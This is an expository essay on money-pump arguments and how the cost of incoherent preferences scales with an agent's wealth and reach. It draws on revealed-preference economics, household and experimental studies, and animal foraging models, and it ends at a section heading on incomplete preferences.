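# Does Incoherence Cost an Agent More or Less as Its Resources and Reach Grow?

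## What incoherence is and how its cost is measured

An agent can be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. It is coherent when its choices and beliefs fit together under stated rules. Under one such rule, transitivity, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The rules also include the laws of probability, so an agent that gives rain a 70% chance should give a dry day 30%. Incoherence is any violation of these rules. It can cost an agent money, because an agent with conflicting preferences may pay to switch from one option to another and then pay again to switch back.

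The size of that cost became an issue in debates about AI because of an argument that a sufficiently capable AI system will become coherent, since it would keep losing resources if it didn't. The pressure to become coherent depends on how large those losses are. A system with very large resources may stay incoherent indefinitely if it can absorb the losses, but if they grow with its resources, the pressure remains.

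### Preferences and expected utility

Roughly, an agent prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when both are available. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and is not indifferent between them either, has incomplete preferences.

Expected utility theory extends this to choices under uncertainty. Each final outcome o receives a number u(o), its utility, and a gamble X is worth the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

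$$EU(X)=\sum_{o} P_X(o)\,u(o)$$

If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, a coin flip between the worst and the best is worth 5, so the agent should prefer getting the middle outcome for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) derives expected utility theory, for gambles with finitely many outcomes, from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not reverse their ranking. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh the other outcomes. Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for every axiom except continuity, where the best available argument falls slightly short of being one.

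### A money pump, step by step

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it had at the start but less money. Gustafsson's opening example is an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title outweighs the $500 difference in pay. But the academic prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the better title.

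The academic starts with A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and the academic pays. The dean then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and the academic pays again. The academic then pays a third $20 to get A back. The academic now holds the original contract, has lost $60, and would accept the first offer again.

If the academic had refused every offer, they would have ended up with the same contract and $60 more. Accepting all three is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that, by the agent's own standards, another available option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

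One could reply that the academic should foresee this. In a simpler version, only the last trade costs money. Suppose the agent knows the whole sequence and reasons backwards from the end. It would accept the last trade, so moving from C to B at the second step would leave it with A minus a payment. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C and loses nothing.

Gustafsson grants the point and rearranges the offers. The exploiter now begins by offering to let the agent keep A and end the trading for a small payment. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it declines again, C for A. At the last step the agent would take C. At the second step it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step it is choosing between B and A minus a small payment, and since it prefers A to B by some margin, it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three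 offers. Foresight does not help, because the agent is paying to prevent its own later choices. If its preferences also stay the same when the same small sum is added to every option, the exploiter can lengthen the sequence until the first payment exceeds $1,000,000.

All of this concerns what could happen to an agent. *Money-Pump Arguments* states that the case against cyclic preferences does not rest on their being likely to have bad effects. For a theory of rationality, one possible loss is enough to make that case. An estimate of cost, however, has to start from what agents actually choose and the prices they face.

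### Exploitation and waste

The dean takes the academic's $60. This is exploitation, a loss from incoherence that another party arranges and collects. Waste is a loss from incoherence that nobody collects, where the agent could have had the same things for less.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a small example that contains both. A consumer buys two goods in two periods. In period 1 the goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, and the consumer buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1,2). In period 2 the prices are 2 and 1, and the consumer buys (2,1). In each period the consumer buys more of the more expensive good. Each basket costs 5, for a total of 10, but the other basket would have cost 4 in each period.

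An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, can take advantage of this. In period 1 the arbitrageur sells (1,2) to the consumer for 5 and buys (2,1) on the market for 4. In period 2 the arbitrageur sells (2,1) to the consumer for 5 and buys (1,2) on the market for 4. The arbitrageur ends with the same stock of goods as at the start and a profit of 2, which is 20% of what the consumer spent.

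Without an arbitrageur, the consumer still spends 10 on two baskets that the market offered for 8 in the opposite order. The loss is still 2, but it is now waste instead of the arbitrageur's profit.

Economists had been measuring incoherence along these lines for some time. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, start from a cycle of purchases, in which the consumer bought each basket at a time when the next one in the cycle was affordable, and at least once when it was strictly cheaper. Their money pump index is the arbitrageur's profit on the cycle divided by total spending on it:

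$$\text{MPI}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^{k}\cdot (x^{k}-x^{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^{k}\cdot x^{k}},\qquad x^{n+1}=x^{1}$$

Here x<sup>k</sup> is the basket bought at purchase k, p<sup>k</sup> is the list of prices then, and the dot product of the two is the basket's cost. For the two-period consumer, the index is (1 + 1)/(5 + 5), or 20%. Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur a "fictional character" and take no position on whether real arbitrageurs drive such consumers out of the market.

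If we multiply every quantity in the example by 1,000, the consumer spends 10,000 and loses 2,000, and the index is still 20% because both amounts grow by the same factor. W stands for an agent's resources and s for its waste rate, the share of the value at stake in a decision that the agent loses through incoherence. Scaling up the shopper this way raises W and leaves s unchanged. But a rich agent need not shop like a scaled-up poor one, so we can't infer from this arithmetic how rich agents behave.

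Most incoherent agents have more than one cycle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives the example of a consumer who makes three purchases costing 11, 9 and 15. One pair of purchases forms a cycle that loses 5 out of 20, or 25%. Another pair loses 3 out of 24, or 12.5%, and a cycle through all three loses 7 out of 35, or 20%. The mean is about 19%. The three losses sum to 15, but the cycles share purchases, so the maximum profit from any reordering of the three baskets is 7. Researchers usually report the mean or median over a household's cycles, which comes to about 6% of food spending in the supermarket records that Echenique and colleagues used.

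### Why the two losses are equal

In the two-period example exploitation and waste came to the same figure, and Lanier and colleagues prove that this was no accident. They first define the total money pump as the most an arbitrageur could earn over the whole record of purchases, by selling the consumer each basket in its own period while buying the same set of baskets in the cheapest possible order σ. They then define overspending as the money the consumer spent minus the least money, e<sub>U</sub>, that would have given the same total utility over all periods. Overspending depends on the consumer's utility function U, which nobody observes, so they take the smallest figure that any utility function allows. The theorem is that the two sums are equal:

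$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t} p^{t}\cdot\left(x^{t}-x^{\sigma(t)}\right)\;=\;\min_{U}\left[\sum_{t} p^{t}\cdot x^{t}-e_{U}\right]$$

So the maximum amount an arbitrageur can extract from the consumer equals the minimum amount the consumer could have wasted with no arbitrageur present. It also equals the smallest loss of utility, in money terms, for a consumer who aims to maximise utility minus spending.

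The proof has two parts. First, reordering the baskets leaves the consumer with the same baskets, and so with the same total utility under any utility function. If a reordering saves 2, the consumer therefore overspent by at least 2. Second, the most profitable reordering cannot contain a further pump, because carrying out that pump as well would have produced an even more profitable reordering. Purchases free of pumps always fit some utility function, and under that function the consumer originally overspent by exactly the arbitrageur's profit.

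The result means that an incoherent agent loses at least as much as the best arbitrageur could have taken from its purchases, even if nobody exploits it. A researcher can therefore calculate a minimum for this loss from prices and purchases alone, without knowing what the agent wants. Lanier and colleagues also show that if prices and purchases keep coming from the same distribution, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs earns as much per period in the long run as one who foresees everything.

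The equality depends on a fixed record of purchases. The dean, however, created trades that the academic would not otherwise have made, and he could keep creating them. An exploiter like that can take more than the agent would ever have wasted alone.

It also depends on tastes staying the same from one period to the next, and on an extra unit of money being worth the same in each. Someone who buys umbrellas when it rains and ice cream when it is sunny, and pays more for each at those times, would appear in the data to be open to a money pump without having wasted anything. Echenique and colleagues checked their grocery data for a seasonal effect of this kind and found no evidence of one.

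Empirical work more often uses a rival measure, Sydney Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It measures how far one must shrink the consumer's budgets, when comparing baskets, to eliminate the cycles. Many papers read a score of 0.8 as 20% of income wasted. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to this reading with a two-purchase example in which the score is 0.8 but swapping the purchases would have saved 35%. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as a measure of cost inefficiency and finds no difficulty in interpreting it. The two papers partly agree, since Echenique accepts the language of cost efficiency and objects to the looser talk of wasted income.

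That objection doesn't apply to the money pump index, but another of Echenique's points does. In an example where a consumer alternates between two sets of tastes, moving those tastes further apart can make the measured violation smaller. The index measures the cost of incoherence at the prices an agent happened to face, and it is a poor guide to how disordered the agent's preferences are. A small loss may just mean that those prices left little room to exploit the incoherence.

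### What "does the cost shrink?" can mean

Suppose the academic earns $5 million instead of $5,000, and the dean still charges $20 a swap. The academic still loses $60 in one round, but that is now 0.0012% of salary instead of 1.2%. How much the loss matters to the academic depends on what they use money for. If they spend it on personal comfort, $60 hardly matters at the higher salary. If they spend every spare dollar on vaccines, and there are always more people to vaccinate, the $60 matters exactly as much as before.

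For the enlarged shopper, the amount lost rises a thousandfold while the share stays at 20%. That loss is no worse than before for an agent that cares about proportional changes in its resources, but a thousand times worse for one that counts every unit equally. The claim that "the cost shrinks with wealth" can therefore be true of the share and false of the amount for the same agent. The choice of unit also affects published findings. *Measuring Rationality* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2019) found that correlations between measured rationality and traits such as education or income can change sign when the unit switches from percentages of spending to dollars. Experimental data were less sensitive to this switch.

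The size of a share also depends on what the loss is divided by. The money pump index divides by spending, so a billionaire who wastes 20% of the grocery bill has a high index but has lost only a tiny fraction of W.

The idea of a larger agent is similarly ambiguous. Resources are what an agent owns and can spend. Reach is the number of decisions, counterparties and outcomes it affects, including things it does not own. Intelligence is skill at working out what to do, which includes noticing one's own inconsistencies. These three need not grow together. An heir can have a fortune but little reach, while a chatbot that owns nothing can advise millions of people. A civil servant who sets national drug-safety thresholds has wide reach on an ordinary salary, and if two of those thresholds conflict, patients bear the loss.

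Wealth, reach and intelligence also affect the cost in different ways. Extra wealth doesn't change the dean's price, but it lets the money pump run longer: at $60 a round, $5,000 lasts 83 rounds and $5 million lasts more than 83,000. Extra reach would bring the academic more deans, and more decisions whose costs fall on other people. Extra intelligence might let the academic spot the cycle after one round and drop one of the three preferences. If the academic keeps all three, seeing further ahead is not enough to prevent the losses, as the version with the upfront payment showed.

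## How the loss changes with wealth

There is a simple argument that wealth protects an incoherent agent. A billionaire with the academic's circular preferences would hardly notice the dean's fees. Most of a billionaire's purchases are small relative to their fortune, the losses from mistakes in those purchases are smaller still, and one dollar more or less makes almost no difference to them. If this is right, an agent has less reason to sort out its preferences as it gets richer.

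Each step of the argument is true of some agents. The argument works if the agent's spending grows more slowly than its wealth, if its mistakes become rarer or milder as it gets richer, or if it runs out of good uses for money. If none of these is true, being rich does not protect the agent.

### Turnover and the waste rate

An agent's yearly loss from incoherence, L, is the number of decisions it makes, n, times the average stake, v, times the waste rate, s:

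$$L = n \times v \times s$$

The waste rate here has to be an average weighted by the amount at stake, because wasting half of a $2 purchase matters much less than wasting 1% of a $200,000 one.

Suppose a household that owns $100,000 makes 500 purchases a year at an average of $40 and wastes 5% of what it spends. It spends $20,000 and loses $1,000, or 1% of its wealth. A household that owns $1 million, spends ten times as much and wastes the same share loses $10,000, also 1%. The loss is the same whether the richer household makes 5,000 purchases at $40 or 500 at $400.

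For most households, the number of decisions and the money involved in each can't both grow tenfold with wealth, so the loss can't grow a hundredfold. The richer household would have to make 5,000 purchases a year at $400 each, which comes to $2 million, twice what it owns. A trading firm can turn over its capital many times in a year, so its loss may grow that much.

What matters is the product of n and v, which is the agent's turnover, T. Dividing the loss by wealth gives

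$$\frac{L}{W}=\frac{T}{W}\times s$$

So the share of wealth lost can rise only if turnover rises relative to wealth or the waste rate rises. For many rich agents, turnover falls relative to wealth. Someone a thousand times richer than their neighbour does not eat a thousand times as much, and much of a large fortune sits in assets that the owner rarely trades. This seems to be the soundest argument that rich agents can absorb incoherence. But an owner who buys and sells the whole portfolio every month has an annual turnover of at least twelve times wealth, and any inconsistency in how they value the assets affects all of those trades.

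The loss exponent β combines the two influences. It is the power in "loss is proportional to W<sup>β</sup>", so it is 0 if the agent loses the same number of dollars at every level of wealth, and 1 if it loses the same share. If T/W changes in proportion to W<sup>a</sup> and the waste rate in proportion to W<sup>b</sup>, then

$$\beta = 1 + a + b$$

For example, if turnover grows with the square root of wealth, a is −½. With a constant waste rate β is then ½, and an agent that becomes a hundred times richer loses ten times as many dollars. If turnover instead keeps pace with wealth, the waste rate would have to halve with every doubling of wealth just to keep the dollar loss constant. (These are losses within a single year. A loss that comes out of capital also leaves the agent with less to invest in later years.)

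### What a lost dollar is worth to the agent

How much a loss matters to an agent also depends on how much the agent values an extra dollar. The curvature γ measures how quickly that value falls as wealth grows. In the utility function that economists most often use, an extra dollar is worth W<sup>−γ</sup> to an agent with wealth W. If γ is 0, every dollar counts equally. If γ is 1, doubling wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, doubling wealth cuts it to a quarter.

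For a loss that is small relative to wealth, the cost to the agent is roughly the number of dollars lost times the value of a dollar:

$$\text{cost}\;\approx\; L\times W^{-\gamma}\;\propto\; W^{\beta-\gamma}$$

The loss therefore grows with wealth if β is greater than γ, shrinks if β is less than γ, and stays the same if they are equal.

The table below applies this to an agent that has $10,000 and later has $10 billion, a millionfold increase. We consider one agent at two levels of wealth because comparing how much two different agents mind a loss would require a common scale of utility. The fixed loss is the academic's $60, and the proportional loss is 0.6% of wealth, which is also $60 at $10,000. The last three columns give the cost of the loss at $10 billion as a multiple of its cost at $10,000.

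| Type of loss | Loss at $10,000 | Loss at $10 billion | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (β = 0) | $60 | $60 | 1 | one millionth | one trillionth |
| Proportional (β = 1) | $60 | $60 million | 1 million | 1 | one millionth |

With γ at 2, the agent minds a proportional loss less as it gets richer. Losing $60 million, 0.6% of its wealth, matters to it about as much as losing six thousandths of a cent did when it had $10,000. With γ at 1, it minds losing 0.6% equally at any level of wealth.

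For an agent that values every unit equally, like the one that spends every spare dollar on vaccines, a proportional loss grows with wealth, and the value of each lost dollar does not fall to offset it. At $3 a dose, the agent loses 20 doses to incoherence when it has $10,000. When it has $10 billion, with the same waste rate and relative turnover, it loses 20 million doses, and the last of those doses would have done as much good as the first.

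Whether γ is 0 depends on the world as well as on the agent's goal. If the people who are cheapest to reach get their vaccines first, each further dollar buys fewer doses, and γ rises above 0 even though the agent still values every dose equally. A very rich agent may reach this point even if a poor one with the same goal would not.

Many agents fall between the rows of the table. If β is ½, the same millionfold increase in wealth multiplies the dollar loss by a thousand. The loss as the agent values it is then a thousand times larger if γ is 0, and a thousand times smaller if γ is 1.

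The approximation breaks down when the loss takes up much of what the agent has. If someone with $70 loses $60 and γ is 2, the true loss of utility is seven times what the formula gives. This strengthens the case for absorption when losses are a fixed size, since a loss that would ruin a poor agent is trivial for a rich one. Firms with slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to keep going, have the same kind of protection.

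However, curvature gives less reason to tolerate incoherence than the table might suggest. A richer agent that can pay someone to remove the inconsistency also values those dollars less. An agent with $10 billion may hardly care about losing $60 million, but it would care even less about spending $1 million to prevent the loss.

### Small errors near the best choice

Another reason to expect incoherence to cost little, for rich and poor agents alike, is that the loss shrinks faster than the error. Take a consumer who divides $1,000 between two goods and whose utility is the square root of the product of the two amounts spent. An even split is best. A 60/40 split is as good as $980 spent in the best way, so the error costs 2%. A 55/45 split halves the error but cuts the cost to about 0.5%, a quarter as much, and a 51/49 split costs 20 cents.

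The same thing happens near any smooth optimum. If e is the size of the error, x* the best choice and V the value of a choice, then for small errors

$$V(x^*+e)\approx V(x^*)-k\,e^2$$

where k is a constant that depends on the problem. There is no term in e itself, because if a small step in one direction produced a proportional gain, x* would not have been the best choice. Economists call losses of this kind second-order. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen drew attention to them in 1985, arguing that people who depart slightly from their best choice lose very little themselves, although their behaviour can have much larger effects on the economy as a whole.

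A consumer who chooses 55/45 one month and 45/55 the next, at the same prices and with the same tastes, is clearly inconsistent. Yet this costs only about 0.5% of the budget each month.

Not every kind of incoherence produces second-order losses. The academic's payments to the dean buy nothing, so halving the dean's fee only halves the loss. The second-order result also helps little with all-or-nothing choices, where there may be no option close to the best one. And because second-order losses grow faster than the error, large errors can still be serious. A 70/30 split, twice as far from even as 60/40, loses more than 8%.

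A second-order loss is still a share of what the agent spends. At a waste rate of 0.5%, an agent that spends $1,000 loses $5 and one that spends $1 billion loses $5 million. Wealth lowers the waste rate only if richer agents make smaller errors. If an agent with a hundred times the wealth and spending makes errors a tenth of the size, its waste rate is a hundred times lower and it loses the same number of dollars. This would bring β down from 1 to 0. Whether β falls that far depends on how fast waste rates actually fall as agents get richer.

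### What household records show

Echenique and colleagues used supermarket records from 494 households in a large city in the American Midwest, covering June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for cycles of two, three or four periods. They found at least one cycle in 396 households. The typical loss was 6%, or $12.80 on average monthly food spending of $213. Only a handful of households had typical losses above 10%.

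That 6% is the loss on only the purchases that form a cycle, so it is higher than the waste rate in the loss formula. Households with any violation had a median of two inconsistent pairs of periods, out of 325 possible pairs. Two pairs cover at most four of the 26 periods, and a 6% loss on four periods is about 1% of food spending over the two years.

Even this estimate may be too high, because Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. They found that price errors as large as the typical coupon discount could explain every violation. The test is lenient, but even errors a fifth as large could explain all but about 5% of the measured losses. So the records are compatible with a waste rate of about 1% or one close to zero.

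Households with incomes above $20,000 a year had milder violations than poorer households, but there was no sign of further improvement above $45,000. Compared with households below $20,000, the index was an estimated 0.018 lower for those between $20,000 and $45,000 and 0.015 lower for those above $45,000. If waste rates halved with every doubling of income, the top group should have done clearly better than the middle one. The comparison is also in percentages, and Allen and Rehbeck found that such correlations can change sign in dollars, which is a reason for caution.

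Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, instead measured consistency with an experiment on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 problems, participants divided points between two accounts, with a different exchange rate between the accounts each time. They knew that the computer would pay out only one account and that each was equally likely to be chosen. A point was worth €0.25, and the most anyone could earn was about €25.

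The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.881, about 12% short of full consistency. The shortfall was 3.3 percentage points larger for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes. Choi and colleagues describe this gap as earnings that people "waste", but Echenique disputes this kind of interpretation.

If that reading is right, the gap, which is a little over a quarter of the 12% average, would slow the growth of the loss with wealth but not stop it. Assume that a household with twice the money also has twice the turnover, and that its waste rate is a quarter lower. It then loses one and a half times as many dollars as the poorer household, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The assumption about turnover is untested here. With this β, the cost would still rise with wealth for an agent with γ at 0, but it would fall for one with γ at 1.

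Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever was most involved in the household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those with scores one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. At the sample's average wealth of €164,130, 18% is about €30,000. The main estimate comes from only 517 households and is imprecise. When they measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms, the estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

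The experimental score may be a sign of general skill at financial decisions. If so, much of the more consistent people's extra wealth comes from that skill and not from the absence of preference cycles. These people were more likely to own a home and kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts. Dutch tax law strongly favours homeowners with mortgages, so buying a home was often a good financial decision, but renting instead does not necessarily violate transitivity.

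That interpretation works only if people who are consistent in the experiment tend to be consistent elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases for 1,055 people, who also made 22 choices in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the two scores were uncorrelated across people on all four measures of inconsistency they tried, including the money pump index.

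In a second experiment with 302 customers, Chen and colleagues compared choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger, and food. The correlations between these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, scores for different kinds of food and for different years mostly had correlations below 0.2. Measurement problems probably explain some of these low correlations, since researchers have to reconstruct a shopper's budget and tastes may change with the season. When Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about tastes, the correlations within the supermarket rose, but those between the supermarket and the experiment did not.

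This matters for any attempt to estimate β, because it suggests that an agent's waste rate depends on the setting. Groceries are a small part of what a rich household does with its money, so we can infer little from a low waste rate on groceries about its waste on property, investments or a business. Wealth was also a weaker predictor of consistency in the Chinese data than in the Dutch data. Family income did not predict the main consistency score in the experiment or in the supermarket, although people with high incomes did somewhat better on a stricter score that also penalised choosing plainly worse gambles.

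People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, scoring about 0.024 higher for every ten additional shopping days a month. Practice may explain this. If so, the number of decisions matters separately from their size, because an agent gets better at a kind of decision by making more of them. Averaging could also explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues averaged each person's purchases by month, and an average over many trips is likely to be smoother than an average over a few.

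### Whether having less makes people more consistent

The household comparisons suggest that the rich are at least as consistent as the poor. Another line of research has found that the rich are less consistent. Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015), in *Scarcity Frames Value*, looked at a different rule of coherence, that a thing should be worth the same to someone however it is presented.

In one test, 1,898 Americans imagined being on a beach and said how much they would pay for a bottle of beer that a friend would fetch. Some were told the beer came from a fancy hotel and others that it came from a run-down grocery store, but it was the same beer and they would drink it in the same place. People with above-median incomes offered $6.80 for the hotel beer and $5.46 for the grocery beer. People with lower incomes offered $6.21 and $5.71, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

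Another test comes closer to a dominated choice. Some participants rated a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. Others rated the same gamble, except that they would lose 5 cents if they didn't win. The second gamble is worse, but people with higher incomes gave it an average rating of 11.6 out of 20, compared with 8.3 for the first. People with lower incomes gave the second an average of 10.4 and the first 9.2.

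Shah and colleagues attribute this to what people think about when they consider a purchase. Someone short of money who considers buying a beer thinks of other things the money could buy, such as lunch or a bus fare. Those alternatives are the same wherever the beer is sold, so they provide a steadier standard than the hotel does. When asked what would influence how much they would pay, people with lower incomes chose such trade-offs more often than people with higher incomes, who more often chose the place.

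Income is correlated with many other things, so Shah and colleagues also created scarcity themselves. They gave 73 people a total of either 75 or 250 seconds to play a trivia game, then asked how big a loss 10 seconds would feel like. People with plenty of time rated the loss 8.3 out of 11 on average after thinking about their time per round, and 6.5 after thinking about their total time. People with little time rated it 8.3 and 8.8, which do not differ reliably. The sample is small, but scarcity caused the difference between the groups in this experiment.

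Other effects did not depend on income. Poorer and richer participants responded the same way to a problem about a lost theatre ticket, to an arbitrary number mentioned before they named a price, and to a problem about how people weigh probabilities. So scarcity may reduce inconsistency that comes from not knowing what something is worth, but not other kinds. In a larger preregistered experiment with 3,442 people, *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient* (2023) again found that context tended to affect people with low incomes less, particularly when scarcity was on their minds.

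Most of these choices were hypothetical, but *Poor and Rational* (Fehr, Fink and Jack, 2020) reports real ones, from a study of 3,059 small-scale farming households in Zambia. Partway through a survey, each participant received one of two household items of similar value, chosen at random. At the end, they could exchange it for the other. If receiving an item didn't affect people's preferences, half of them should have received the one they liked less and traded it. Participants traded in only about 35% of 5,842 decisions. This is the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one already has it. It breaks the rule that a choice between two things should not depend on which one the agent received first.

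The farmers traded more when they had less, which brought them closer to the 50% benchmark. Households in the poorest fifth by assets were about 5 percentage points more likely to trade than those in the richest fifth. In the hungry season before the harvest, when food and cash run low, people were 7 to 12 points more likely to trade than at harvest. A wider trial had randomly varied which villages could get a small loan of grain or cash and when, so Fehr and colleagues could also compare households with and without a loan. Those without one were about 18 points more likely to trade than those that had received one in the previous three weeks.

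Fehr and colleagues then raised the stakes directly by offering some people a choice between two items worth $14, about 28% of an average household's monthly income. These people were about 10 percentage points more likely to trade than people offered the usual items in the same survey round. This effect is close to that of the hungry season and suggests people choose more carefully when a choice matters more to them. Scores on cognitive tests did not predict who traded, so the difference probably did not come from clearer thinking in general.

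The curvature γ helps explain this. A choice with stake v matters to the agent in proportion to v × W<sup>−γ</sup>. If γ is above 0, a bar of soap matters less to the farmer after the harvest than before, so the farmer has less reason to think about whether to swap it. Wealth then makes a lost dollar easier to bear but also makes the agent more willing to lose it, so the waste rate on small decisions can rise with wealth.

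This supports part of the absorption view and undermines another part. The rich agent grows careless mainly about things that are small relative to its wealth, so by its own standards it still loses little on each one. With γ at 1, it should give a choice over 1% of its wealth the same attention at any level of wealth. But its dollar losses don't necessarily shrink, and on small decisions they may well grow. An agent with γ at 0 has no reason to become careless in this way, because a given stake matters equally to it whether it is rich or poor.

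USC Schaeffer Center's *poverty and decision making*, a summary of research on poverty, describes a comparison of people surveyed just before payday with people surveyed just after it. The first group had 15–20% less cash and about a third less in the bank, but its choices about risk and about money over time were just as consistent. This is a weaker test of scarcity than the Zambian one, because people who expect to be paid within days are not much poorer than people who have just been paid.

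The same theory can also predict the opposite result. According to *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, the theory holds that scarcity uses up some of people's mental capacity and focuses their attention on managing what is scarce. The first effect should make choices worse, while the second should improve choices that directly involve the scarce resource and worsen others. Poorer people might compare the prices of two beers more consistently but overlook the interest rate on a loan.

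### Which way causation runs

In the Netherlands the more consistent people were richer, while in Zambia people became more consistent when they were poorer. The studies measured different kinds of incoherence, which may explain some of the difference. But both results could be true of the same kind of incoherence, because the studies made different comparisons. The Dutch study compares people after they have lived for decades with the results of their own decisions. The Zambian study compares similar people, or the same people in different months, as their resources change.

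Consistency could lead to wealth, wealth could lead to consistency, or something else could lead to both. Choi and colleagues favour the first explanation and treat consistency as a sign of good decision-making. To check whether other differences between households explained their result, they added past income, attitudes to risk, a personality test and expected lifespan to their analysis, and the estimated link between consistency and wealth hardly changed. Adding scores from a short reasoning test lowered it somewhat, and those scores also predicted wealth.

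These checks make it less likely that a third factor explains everything, but they do much less to rule out that wealth improves consistency. People with investments get practice dividing money between risky options, which is what the experiment asked people to do. Dutch households with similar incomes can have very different amounts of practice, so adding past income to the analysis would not reveal this difference.

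The Zambian loans give the best evidence on how extra resources affect an agent's choices, because eligibility was random. The results are evidence against the idea that money itself makes people more consistent. But the loans were small, and households had to repay them within about six months. Unlike a lasting fortune, they did not give households time to hire advisers or learn a new skill.

If consistent people tend to become rich, the rich people we observe are partly a selected group, and comparing them with the poor overstates the effect of wealth. An incoherent agent that suddenly receives a fortune will not acquire their habits. It may waste the same share on large decisions and a larger share on small ones, and it will have far more to lose. The household studies also cover households with far less wealth than the agents in the table. The richest household with a consistency score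 in the Dutch data had about €4 million, so an estimate for an agent with $10 billion extrapolates the pattern to a fortune more than two thousand times as large.

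## Inconsistencies that cost nothing at any level of wealth

Some violations of the coherence rules leave the agent with everything it could have had. The waste rate s is then zero, so the loss is zero however large the agent's fortune, however many decisions it makes, and however much is at stake.

### When the best choice depends on the agent's state

Consider a small animal trying to survive the winter. It can store at most 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and starves if its reserves reach zero. In each period it forages in one of the patches available to it, where it finds either two units of food or none, and where a predator may kill it. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal making the best possible choices in such a situation can violate transitivity. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016),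 in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give the odds for three patches:

| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When only two of the patches are available at a time and the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38, it does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle.

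C beats B at any level of reserves, because it has more food and the same danger. The puzzle is why the animal should risk meeting a predator for B's slightly better food but not for C's much better food. Houston and colleagues explain that an option can act as insurance against a run of bad luck. If the animal's reserves have fallen to 14 and it forages in C from then on, the chance that it starves before its reserves are full again is less than one in a million, compared with about 6% if it has only B. With C available, it can therefore safely spend its time in A while its reserves are higher. With only B, it needs to start building up reserves there long before they run low.

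Above 38, the animal has enough reserves to choose A over B as well, and its choices fit the ranking A, C, B. When its reserves are very low, food matters more than avoiding predators, and its choices fit the ranking C, B, A. So as its reserves grow, its choices go from transitive to cyclic and back to transitive. No loss exponent could describe this pattern, because the animal makes the best available choice at every level and so loses nothing.

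Suppose the animal removed the cycle by choosing C over A, while still choosing B over A and C over B. When A and C were the available patches, it would then spend roughly ten times as much of its life exposed to predators.

One could object that the animal is not really incoherent, because the labels A, B and C leave out part of what it is choosing. Choosing A over C means foraging in A now with C available later, while choosing A over B would mean foraging in A now with only B available later. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about later research on the same subject, argues that a preference that holds when someone expects an option to be available later need not hold in all circumstances.

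The cycle disappears if the animal has to settle in one patch for good. Starting with full reserves, it would survive for about 1,600 periods on average in A, 60,000 in B and 100,000 in C. It would rank C first, B second and A last, so nobody could money-pump it by selling it permanent access to one patch after another.

The same reasoning applies to some human choices. The University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A when those are the only two, but buy A when house C is also available. The choice between A and B can depend on C because houses take different amounts of time to renovate, and a developer who is busy with one cannot start on another.

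Redescribing the options can explain away cycles like this too easily. The academic could say that an assistant professorship is a different option when offered to a full professor than when offered to an associate professor. If any such difference counted, no choices could violate transitivity. A redescription should count only if it picks out something that matters to the agent's goals. The animal's fallback patch counts because it changes the animal's chance of survival, but the academic's distinction does not, because the academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and gets nothing along the way that makes up for the loss.

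An observer who sees only the choices may be unable to tell these cases apart. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) notes that an option's value depends partly on the state of the animal choosing it, which is easy to model but makes experiments hard to interpret. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey called Ada chose between pairs of foods, and several of her choices formed cycles when she was full. She may have become careless because little was at stake, as the Zambian farmers may have after the harvest, or her tastes may have changed as she ate. A money pump index would count the cycles as a loss in either case.

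### Incomplete preferences

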